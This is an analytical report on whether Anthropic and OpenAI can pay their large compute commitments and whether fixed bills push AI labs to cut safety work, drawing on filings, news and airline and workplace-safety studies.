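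## The revenue needed to pay the bills

Anthropic can't cheaply leave most of its contracts, and the same is probably true of OpenAI, so both have to get the money from customers, savings or investors. If Anthropic keeps spending about 55% of its revenue on compute and pays its bills from revenue alone, it will need to earn an average of about $211 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. That is roughly three times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

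### The calculation

A lab can't spend all its revenue on compute, because it also has to pay for staff, marketing and the fees of companies that resell its models. It may also have savings, or be able to raise money from investors. The revenue it needs over a given period is therefore:

> required revenue = (compute payments due − payments covered by cash and new capital) ÷ share of revenue spent on compute

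Suppose a lab owes $100 million for compute next year, plans to pay $20 million of that from savings, and can spend half its revenue on compute. The lab then needs $160 million of revenue, half of which will cover the remaining $80 million.

### What Anthropic needs to earn

Anthropic's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November 2026, showed that it owed $69.8 billion in the twelve months from 30 September and about $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That leaves $377.7 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Anthropic later raised the twelve-month figure to $70.7 billion, which barely changes this average. Tom's Hardware used a different method and estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year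 once suppliers had delivered the capacity.

Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, or $8.95 billion of $16.29 billion. The share rose from about 48% in the second quarter to 58% in the third, when Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and had $16.96 billion in revenue.

Anthropic's other costs came to about 45% of revenue in the third quarter, so 55% was also roughly the most it could have spent on compute without an operating loss. Some of those costs used no cash, including $2 billion of charges for its donation programme. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit margin, which leaves out share-based pay and similar items. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts that margin at about 15% for the quarter. If Anthropic had spent it on compute as well, compute would have taken 73% of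 revenue.

The table shows the revenue Anthropic would need at each share if it used none of its cash.

| Share of revenue spent on compute | Where the share comes from | Revenue needed, October 2026 to September 2027 | Average yearly revenue needed, October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Illustration, with more room for profit | $175 billion | $291 billion |
| 48% | Second quarter of 2026 | $145 billion | $242 billion |
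| 55% | First half of 2026 | $127 billion | $211 billion |
| 58% | Third quarter of 2026 | $120 billion | $200 billion |
| 73% | Third quarter, with the adjusted margin also spent on compute | $96 billion | $159 billion |
| 100% | Nothing left for any other cost | $70 billion | $116 billion |

These results are approximate because the shares come from compute expenses in Anthropic's accounts, and a company can record an expense at a different time from when it pays, especially for leases.

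Anthropic looks able to pay the next year's bill. To earn $127 billion in twelve months, it would have to increase its revenue by about 27% a quarter. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down sharply from about 145% in the second. Anthropic put its adjusted run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Even if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, 55% of it would pay about $37 billion of the year's bill. Anthropic could cover the other $32 billion or so from the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments.

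The later years depend much more on growth. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that a run rate of $65 billion was about a third of the revenue Anthropic projected for 2028, which implies about $195 billion. If Anthropic meets that projection, its 2028 revenue will be a little below the average the contracts require at a 55% share.

Anthropic has beaten its forecasts before. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cites an earlier projection of $70 billion in revenue for 2028, but Anthropic's adjusted run rate was already about $71 billion at the end of September 2026. An error that large is also a reason to be unsure about the new forecast.

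Changes to the contracts would also change how much revenue Anthropic needs. Its own total excludes $125–150 billion for later TPU capacity. If it spread that spending evenly over 2028 to 2031, it would need another $57–68 billion of revenue a year, assuming 55% of revenue goes to compute. Leaving the SpaceX agreements would cut the required revenue by up to $68 billion a year until some time in 2029, but Anthropic would also lose machines that could help it earn that revenue.

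Using cash makes the biggest difference to the revenue Anthropic needs. With the money from its share offering, it has about $237 billion, before subtracting anything it has spent since September. If it spent all of that on compute by the end of 2030, its revenue would have to average about $90 billion a year from October 2026, compared with $191 billion if it used none. It is unlikely to spend it all, because it would then start 2031 with no cash and about $448 billion still to pay. But Anthropic could use its cash to keep paying its suppliers through several years of disappointing sales.

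Shareholders may expect more revenue than the contracts require. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Its market value was around $2 trillion after its first day of trading. Pressure to keep the share price up could therefore push Anthropic to grow faster than it must to pay its compute bills.

### What OpenAI needs to earn

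OpenAI has not published a payment schedule, so this calculation uses its spending plans. As of July 2026, it planned to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and to burn $278 billion of cash, meaning it would spend that much more than its business brings in. If investors and lenders cover the burn, customers have to provide the other $578 billion, or about $116 billion a year, plus enough to cover OpenAI's other costs.

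If OpenAI spent 55% of its revenue on compute, its revenue would have to average about $210 billion a year over the five years. At 70%, the average would have to be $165 billion. Stan reports that OpenAI projected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030.

If revenue grows at a constant rate of about 77% a year between those two years, it will total around $760 billion, and OpenAI will have to spend about 76% of it on compute. If revenue instead grows by the same dollar amount each year, it will total $965 billion and the share will be 60%. Both shares are higher than Anthropic's 55%. OpenAI may be planning to keep its other costs very low for its size, or its partners may pay for some of the $856 billion, in which case customers would have to provide less than $578 billion.

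OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It spent close to $6 billion on sales and marketing alone, nearly half of its revenue. OpenAI had still beaten its own revenue target of $10 billion.

In April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed important internal targets for revenue and adoption, which raised concern about whether it could support its spending. Chivers (2026), summarising the report in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, writes that Anthropic had gained ground in coding and business sales and that Google had taken part of OpenAI's consumer market. Chivers also suggests that OpenAI may have renegotiated its Microsoft partnership to shore up its revenue. The new cap on what OpenAI pays Microsoft should at least leave it more of its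 revenue to spend on compute.

A fairly small revenue shortfall can seriously damage a plan like OpenAI's. If the company's revenue grew steadily to 2030 but came in 10% below plan each year, it would bring in about $76 billion less over the period. With costs unchanged, its cash burn would rise from $278 billion to about $354 billion, an increase of 27%.

OpenAI's sales seem to have recovered since April. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attributed the rise to a doubling of its enterprise business and said the first half of the year was particularly hard. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI is ahead of the steady path from $36 billion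 to $350 billion, which requires about $64 billion for the whole of 2027.

### Customers can leave sooner than the labs can

Both calculations assume that customers will keep buying, but most of Anthropic's customers haven't promised to. By June, customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of services. Even if they paid all of that within a year, it would cover only about 15% of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owed for the twelve months from September.

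Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company also told them it expects its growth rate to decline over time. The two statements are compatible, since a company can grow more slowly in percentage terms and still add a lot of revenue. But Anthropic is less able to withstand a year of weak sales than a company whose costs fall when its sales do.

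Suppose Anthropic is on course to earn $127 billion in a year and owes $69.8 billion for compute, which is 55% of its revenue. If customers cut their spending by a fifth, revenue would fall to about $102 billion, and the same compute bill would take up 69% of it. Anthropic would have to cut other costs, draw on its cash or raise more money. The company has warned that slower growth than it expects could strain its liquidity and make it more likely to default on financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

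Some customers doubt that AI is worth what they pay for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

Anthropic's sales don't yet show customers pulling back. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, so losing a few would not be disastrous. But these figures come from a boom and are weak evidence of how customers would behave in a downturn.

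Customers also switch quickly to newer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic therefore has to keep releasing competitive models to maintain its sales, so a long release delay would be costly even if it kept selling its existing ones.

### Demand and falling costs

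Anthropic's main answer to worries about its bills is that customers want more than it can supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, about half its compute costs, on expensive short-term capacity, which supports this claim. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this spending to the company's move from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72.

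At that rate, short-term compute would cost $20 billion a year. Capacity from the long-term contracts can replace some of that short-term compute, so Anthropic doesn't need new customers for every new machine. It is harder to know whether there would be enough demand for several times the present capacity, because no lab has had that much to sell.

Anthropic could also earn more from the same compute bill by moving machines from research to serving customers, if it had unmet demand. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving customers, and it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the cost of serving them. It couldn't take machines from research for long without falling behind, since most of its revenue comes from recent models.

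Cheaper tasks help in a similar way. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, and that the company preserved its margins. A fixed amount of compute can bring in more revenue if it can do more tasks.

But customers also pay less for each task. After a 40% cut, they have to buy about 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. Rivals are cutting prices too. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and that the Chinese company Moonshot offers a model at half the price of Opus 5.5. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. Usage would have to rise tenfold to offset that cut. Even then, Anthropic would have to keep its share of the spending to maintain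 its revenue, and its payments to suppliers would stay the same.

### Cash and new capital

Anthropic has plenty of money for now. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose along with the company's valuation. Its operating loss was $1.26 billion. thezvi calculates that Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion, and points out that the company still had most of the money it had ever raised.

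The share offering brought in much more. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set a week earlier, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that goes to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and most of the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent company, all of which supply it with computing power or chips.

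Dario Amodei said after the listing that the company was in a stronger financial position and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety. The cash makes that promise easier to keep, because Anthropic could miss its revenue targets for some time and still pay its suppliers.

OpenAI depends more on money it has yet to raise. It closed a $122 billion funding round earlier in 2026, and in the autumn it was seeking about $30 billion more at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, partly in case its own listing is delayed (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Altman has put that listing off until 2027 and called 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). If investors pay in full, the two rounds will cover about 55% of the $278 billion OpenAI expects to burn by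 the end of 2030. Unless it has large savings from earlier years, it will have to raise most of the remaining $126 billion by selling shares or borrowing.

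## How fixed bills change a company's incentives, and what other industries show

In basic economics, a bill that a company must pay whatever it decides can't make one decision better than another. By that reasoning, a lab's large fixed compute bills shouldn't make it less willing to pause, even though it seems obvious that they would.

### Why a fixed bill shouldn't matter

Suppose a lab must choose between releasing a new model now and delaying it for a year of safety work. Releasing it would bring in $150 million, with a 30% chance of an accident that would cost the lab $400 million, so the expected cost is $120 million. Delaying would bring in $50 million from older models, with no risk of an accident. The lab also owes a fixed sum for compute:

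- If the bill is $40 million, releasing loses $10 million on average and delaying makes $10 million.
- If the bill is $140 million, releasing loses $110 million on average and delaying loses $90 million.

Delaying is better by $20 million in both cases. The larger bill makes the lab poorer, but it lowers the payoff of both options by the same amount. On this argument, leaders who say they can't pause because of their compute bills are either mistaken or making an excuse, since a pause would cost them the same revenue even if they owed nothing.

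The argument is correct if the bill affects nothing else, but the bill can affect other things in at least four ways.

### When the bill does matter

With a fixed bill, using the machines costs little extra. Suppose the lab paid only for the compute it used, and the release needed $40 million of compute that a delay didn't. Delaying would then save that money and be better by $60 million. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab owes the $40 million either way, so delaying is better by only $20 million. If the accident would cost $300 million instead of $400 million, the lab would delay if it paid by usage but release under the take-or-pay contract.

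This effect applies to rich labs as well as those short of money. It gives a lab a reason to keep its machines in use, but any use, including safety tests, serves that purpose. It is therefore a much weaker reason to refuse a training pause in which safety researchers or existing customers could use the machines.

The bill also matters if the lab might be unable to pay it. Suppose the lab owes $140 million and has $60 million in cash. If it delays, it will have $110 million in total and go bankrupt, leaving its shareholders with nothing. If it releases, there is a 70% chance of no accident, in which case it will have $70 million left after paying the bill. An accident would bankrupt it, but the shareholders can't lose more than they put in. Releasing is therefore worth $49 million to them on average, so they prefer it, even though delaying is still better by $20 million once the losses to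 suppliers and accident victims are counted.

If the same lab had $500 million in cash, it could pay all its costs, including those of the accident. Delaying would leave it with $410 million and releasing with $390 million on average, so the shareholders would again prefer to delay.

The lab with $60 million in cash needs only another $30 million to survive a delay, and investors could provide it. Their decision may depend on how fast the lab appears to be growing. They can see that revenue is $50 million instead of the expected $150 million, but they can't easily tell whether that is because the lab is being careful or because its customers are losing interest. A lab that has to raise money soon therefore has a reason to keep releasing models even if its leaders would prefer to wait.

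Lastly, managers who signed a large contract may want to show that they were right, and so keep expanding after the case for expansion has weakened. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) describes a related case, in which US oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they should have been shrinking. Estimates of what they got back ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Jensen argues that managers gain power and pay from growth, and that cutbacks threaten the careers of people working on the cancelled projects, so companies often don't cut back without a crisis. The oil companies had too much cash and no large bill forcing them to spend it, so this is evidence that managers resist cutting back, but only weak evidence that past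 commitments are the cause.

### What economic theory says about debt

Economists have written much more about debt than about take-or-pay contracts. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, modelled two competing companies that first choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before they know how good the market will be. Leaving out the rival's output, the value of a company to its shareholders is:

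> V = ∫ (R(q, z) − D) f(z) dz, for all z above ẑ

Here q is output, z is the state of the market (higher is better), f(z) is how likely each state is, R is operating profit and D is the debt. The threshold ẑ is the state in which profit just covers the debt. Lenders take everything in states below ẑ, so shareholders ignore those states when they choose output.

More debt raises the threshold, so shareholders ignore more of the bad states. Extra output usually pays least in bad states, because the company is left with goods it can't sell profitably. Shareholders who ignore those states therefore want to produce more. Brander and Lewis compare this to a football team that is losing late in a game and takes risks it would normally avoid, since it can't do worse than lose.

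Skipping safety tests works similarly to extra output in this model. A company gains from it if nothing goes wrong, and if something goes badly wrong, a company close to bankruptcy passes much of the loss to others.

The result depends on when the extra effort raises profits. If advertising, for example, increases sales most when demand is weak, debt makes a company advertise less, because lenders would get much of the benefit. The costs of bankruptcy also matter. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, found that if these costs are a fixed sum, more debt leads to more output. If they are proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt grows. A moderate bill could therefore make a company more cautious.

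*The Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) showed that debt can also stop a company from making worthwhile investments. Suppose a company with no other assets owes $8 million, and its shareholders can put $10 million into a project worth $15 million. The lenders would take $8 million of the proceeds, leaving the shareholders with only $7 million, so they would refuse to invest. In general, shareholders invest only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the debt.

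Myers's argument applies to any spending a company can choose to cut, including maintenance, training and research. At a lab, that includes both safety work and capability research, so a lab in serious financial trouble might slow both. Myers also explains why lenders can't solve the problem by contract. They could require the company to make every worthwhile investment, but managers estimate what an investment is worth and can always give a low estimate. An investor who wanted a lab to promise "adequate" safety testing would have the same difficulty.

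Jensen takes a more favourable view of debt. Managers of a company with more cash than good projects tend to waste it on growth, and debt forces them to pay it out, so a heavily indebted lab might drop its more reckless projects. But Jensen says the effect is weaker for companies that are growing fast, have profitable projects and must keep raising money, because investors already check on them each time they ask for more. OpenAI fits this description well, although investors may check its growth more closely than its safety.

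### How take-or-pay differs from debt

A take-or-pay minimum resembles debt in that the lab owes a fixed sum and may go bankrupt if it can't pay. The arguments about shareholders ignoring bad outcomes and companies cutting worthwhile spending should therefore apply to both, and most clearly to Anthropic's equipment leases, which are its tightest contracts.

Compute commitments differ from debt mainly in what the payments buy. A lab that pays its compute bill gets machines it can use to train and sell models, while a company that repays a loan gets nothing new because it has already spent the money. Jensen's argument that debt disciplines managers therefore applies poorly to compute commitments, because loan payments take money away from managers who want to expand, while a compute commitment requires them to spend it on expansion.

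A compute commitment combines two effects that economists usually study separately. Brander and Lewis assumed that a company's equipment was fixed so that they could isolate the effect of debt, but they note that investing in equipment that makes production cheaper also commits a company to compete harder. A compute contract has this effect and also creates a bill, so it probably encourages a lab to expand more than an ordinary loan of the same size would.

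A contract is easier to undo than a factory, since both sides can agree to change it. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) applies this to the Brander and Lewis model. The chance to renegotiate can remove the debt's effect on the company's behaviour if both sides know the same facts, but the effect can survive if one side knows more than the other. A lab that asks a supplier for relief during a safety pause probably knows more than the supplier, which can't be sure whether the lab has found a danger or just lost customers.

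### Airlines

Airlines are a useful comparison because they spend money on safety that passengers can't easily observe, and governments record their accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to estimate how an airline's operating margin, its profit as a share of revenue, related to its accidents the following year. She allowed for the number and length of its flights, its experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in aviation over time.

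An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate is not very precise, but the relationship became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the relationship is explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

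The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more tightly. Her measure of profit leaves out interest payments, so the study shows what happened when business was poor but gives little direct evidence about the effect of fixed bills.

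Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, argue that in theory more debt could make an airline safer, by leading managers to invest more efficiently, or more dangerous, by leading them to take less care because others would bear part of the loss. In their data, the harmful effect outweighed the beneficial one only for airlines in financial difficulty. This fits the example above, in which the bill changed the shareholders' preference when the lab had $60 million in cash but not when it had $500 million.

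A later study by Madsen found a more complicated pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Risk was therefore highest when an airline was close to its goal, perhaps because a small saving could determine whether it met that goal.

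Madsen's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety simply gets worse as money gets tighter, but it fits a study of workplace injuries by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel. According to the blog The Pump Handle, they found higher injury rates at companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. If the same is true of labs, the most dangerous time may be when a release would be just enough to meet a target. Anthropic has at least one such target, in the revenue conditions attached to its Broadcom notes.

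### Workplace injuries and product recalls

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on debt. It matches US government injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. The increase was 6.5% for injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. These effects are larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries.

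Companies with dangerous equipment may also borrow more, so a link between debt and injuries doesn't prove that debt causes injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They compared affected companies with similar unaffected ones. The results were broadly consistent across the three events, and imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by roughly 8 to 12%. The effect was stronger in companies with more debt.

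Companies with large cash balances had fewer workplace injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so it is unclear whether the cash itself reduced injuries.

They argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies short of cash often end up "servicing the debt at the expense of softer claims". They do this even though injuries seem to reduce a company's value, which was 6.1% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate.

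Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after companies broke loan covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. Breaking a covenant gives lenders more say over the company, and the study attributes the decline in safety to the cost-cutting that lenders then demand.

Product recalls are closer to an AI lab's situation, since a lab may have to withdraw a faulty model. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2014 draft of a study by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (published in 2017), which found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. More recalls probably mean more defects, but the finding also means that if debt prevented some recalls, it prevented too few to reverse the pattern.

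### Evidence that points the other way

Although other studies link debt to worse safety, Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer violations in US workplace safety inspections. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the sample was small, that the study didn't compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. These are good reasons to give the study less weight, but its finding may still be right for the companies it covered.

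Debt can also make companies compete less hard. In a 1995 paper, Judith Chevalier studied US supermarket chains that had taken on heavy debt in leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. The share prices of local rivals tended to rise when a chain announced a buyout, and rivals were more likely to open or expand stores where the indebted chains operated. Both findings suggest that the rivals expected weaker competition, the opposite of Brander and Lewis's main prediction.

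These supermarkets are a better comparison for a lab's ordinary loans than for its cloud contracts. Their debt paid for a change of owner and didn't buy any new stores, while a compute commitment gives a lab the machines it needs to expand. If labs did behave like the supermarkets, large bills would make them slower and more careful with money.

### What carries over to AI labs

The companies in these studies bore much of the cost of their own accidents, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines, workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs, and insurers charge more. An AI accident could mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the lab. In the example above, suppose the lab had to bear only $100 million of the $400 million in damage. Its expected cost would fall to $30 million, and releasing would leave it $70 million better off with a fixed bill of any size. If it paid for compute by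 usage, releasing would still leave it $30 million better off. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a lab may have enough reason to release even without a fixed bill, and in that case easier contract terms would do little to change its decision.

Supervision also differs, because US regulators don't yet inspect AI models as closely as the FAA inspects airlines. Rose suggests that FAA oversight may explain why large airlines stayed safe when profits fell. If so, the size of the leading labs may protect the public less than the size of the largest airlines did.

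Fast growth makes the bills easier to pay, but it also leads investors to expect more growth. Anthropic currently resembles a financially healthy airline. Its cash after the share offering was more than three times what it owed within a year, so it can probably delay a model without risking bankruptcy. The bills now affect Anthropic mainly by making the machines cheap to use. OpenAI is more exposed because it still has to raise a lot of money from investors or lenders who will be watching its growth. Either company could come to resemble a struggling airline if its revenue fell well short of its plans for several years.

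The effects in these studies are also fairly small. Changes of 5 to 12% in accidents or injuries suggest that financial strain gradually weakens safety, but they don't show companies ignoring a known danger because they had bills to pay. Most of the cuts were probably in things outsiders rarely see, such as training and maintenance. The nearest equivalents at a lab are the time spent testing a model before release and the share of compute given to safety research, a share Anthropic could reduce without outsiders noticing.

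## Do the commitments cause fast commercialization or reflect what leaders believe?

Airlines and factories tended to become less safe when money was tight. That evidence applies to AI labs only if their compute commitments change how fast they release and sell models. OpenAI and Anthropic might release and sell models just as fast without the commitments, because their leaders expect AI to improve quickly and demand for it to be high.

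### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that the commitments push labs to commercialize quickly. A lab signs for more compute than its current customers can pay for, so it has to find new income before the payments are due. Another is that leaders expect rapid progress and large demand, which leads them both to order compute early and to release models early. In that case, the bills add little pressure of their own.

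In the lock-in account, as in the belief account, leaders first commit to compute based on the sales they expect. The commitment starts to affect their decisions when those expectations change. Suppose a lab expects sales of $200 million a year and commits to buying $100 million of compute a year. Twelve months later, its leaders expect sales of only $120 million. They would now order about $60 million of compute, but they still owe $100 million. They can leave 40% of the machines idle, or cut prices and release new products sooner to use them.

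| Situation | Bills account | Belief account | Lock-in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the large contracts | The lab sells more slowly | The lab already sells fast | The lab already sells fast |
| The lab becomes much richer but its contracts stay the same | It slows down | No change | No change while leaders stay confident |
| A rival can easily pay for its compute | The rival sells more slowly | The rival sells as fast if it has the same beliefs | The rival sells as fast until beliefs change |
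| Leaders come to expect less demand | The lab sells harder | The lab slows down | The lab slows only where it can drop the compute |

The lock-in and belief accounts make the same predictions as long as leaders remain confident. Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore fits both equally well.

### How Altman explains OpenAI's purchases

Sam Altman has mostly said that OpenAI buys compute because people want to use it. His September 2025 blog post "Abundant Intelligence" opens with the growth in the use of AI services, which he expected to continue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* quotes his argument that 10 gigawatts might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that a company short of compute would have to choose between them. He also described compute as the key to increasing revenue. On this reasoning OpenAI buys compute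 to sell more, which is the reverse of the view that it sells more to pay its compute bills.

At the end of October, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how OpenAI could take on $1.4 trillion of commitments with $13 billion of revenue. Altman answered that revenue was well above $13 billion (Ma, 2025). According to PPC Land, he declined to give projections to support the plan, but admitted that "we might screw it up" and called the spending a bet.

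He gave a fuller answer on X on 6 November, after remarks about a government backstop had caused an uproar. ITPro quotes his forecast that OpenAI would end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. CIOL (2025) lists the revenue sources he expected: business customers, consumer devices, robotics, scientific discovery and the sale of computing capacity to others. OpenAI had not yet released several of these products. He named them while explaining how the company would pay, so the post connects future product lines with the compute bill. Advertising isn't on CIOL's list, although OpenAI began testing it about three months later.

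Altman said OpenAI ordered so much compute at once because the risk of a shortage was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". As evidence, he said OpenAI already had to limit customers' usage and postpone new features. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* adds that he said competitors faced the same constraint.

In a later statement quoted by Sherwood News, he acknowledged that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributed it to a belief in a future of universal prosperity. This is close to the view that the commitments reflect what leaders believe. But he had a reason to give this explanation whether or not he believed it. He had to persuade investors to fund the purchases, and few would invest in a company whose chief executive said it was releasing products to pay its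 bills.

### How Amodei explains Anthropic's

Dario Amodei has talked much more about the danger of buying too much. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, he said he was confident about the technology but worried about the economics, because a company could make "a timing error" and suffer badly even if AI fulfilled its promise. *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, published by Sources, reports that he accused unnamed competitors of "YOLOing", or gambling recklessly. He saw nothing wrong in principle with chip suppliers investing in labs that buy their chips, but said these deals become a problem when a lab makes so many that it needs $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

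He set out the arithmetic in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of the year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. On that basis, Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue were then only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the expected growth came a year late.

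Patel objected that this caution didn't fit Amodei's forecasts. Amodei thought there was about an even chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, perhaps three. Patel argued that someone who really expected that should buy as much compute as possible. Amodei replied that he was far less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Companies have to adopt the technology, and a new drug has to go through trials and approval, so trillions of dollars of revenue might arrive one to five years after the breakthrough.

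His reply matters for the belief account because it separates two beliefs that people often confuse, one about when powerful AI will arrive and one about when customers will start spending. A leader can be almost certain that powerful AI is near and still order compute cautiously, because whether the lab can pay depends on when customers start spending. The amount of compute a lab orders is therefore evidence about its sales forecast, and much weaker evidence about how powerful its leaders expect AI to become.

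Amodei also explained why a lab that cared mainly about building stronger models would sell them at all. He said labs without revenue "couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals", and so couldn't buy more compute the following year. This gives a lab a reason to sell quickly even if it has no bills to pay. Compute costs are behind the selling here, as they are when a lab sells to pay its bills, but easier terms on the last contract wouldn't remove this motive because the lab is selling to get the next one.

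Like Altman, Amodei had a commercial interest in what he said. His remarks presented Anthropic as the prudent alternative to OpenAI, but Anthropic's contracts have since grown larger than OpenAI's. Still, he brings up bankruptcy so often that he probably does think about the bills when he makes commercial decisions.

### The commercial record

The table lists the main commercial decisions since August 2025 and says whether anyone has publicly connected them to the cost of compute.

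| Date | Decision | Public link to compute costs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and removes older models from ChatGPT | Altman mentions a shortage of compute, but not its cost |
| About February 2026 | OpenAI begins testing advertisements in ChatGPT | Indirect: OpenAI says advertising supports free access |
| April 2026 | OpenAI gains the right to sell through any cloud company | Chivers suggests OpenAI may be shoring up its revenue |
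| July 2026 | OpenAI cuts prices fivefold | No direct link |
| September 2026 | Anthropic makes its Opus and Fable models cheaper to use | No direct link |
| During 2026 | Anthropic steers business customers to contracts with fixed minimum payments | Kahn ties this to Anthropic's compute contracts |
| During 2026 | Anthropic releases new Opus models more often | No direct link |

Advertising is OpenAI's biggest change of direction. Altman called it a last resort in 2024. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. By October OpenAI was showing them in 89 countries. They appear only in the free version and in Go, a cheap subscription.

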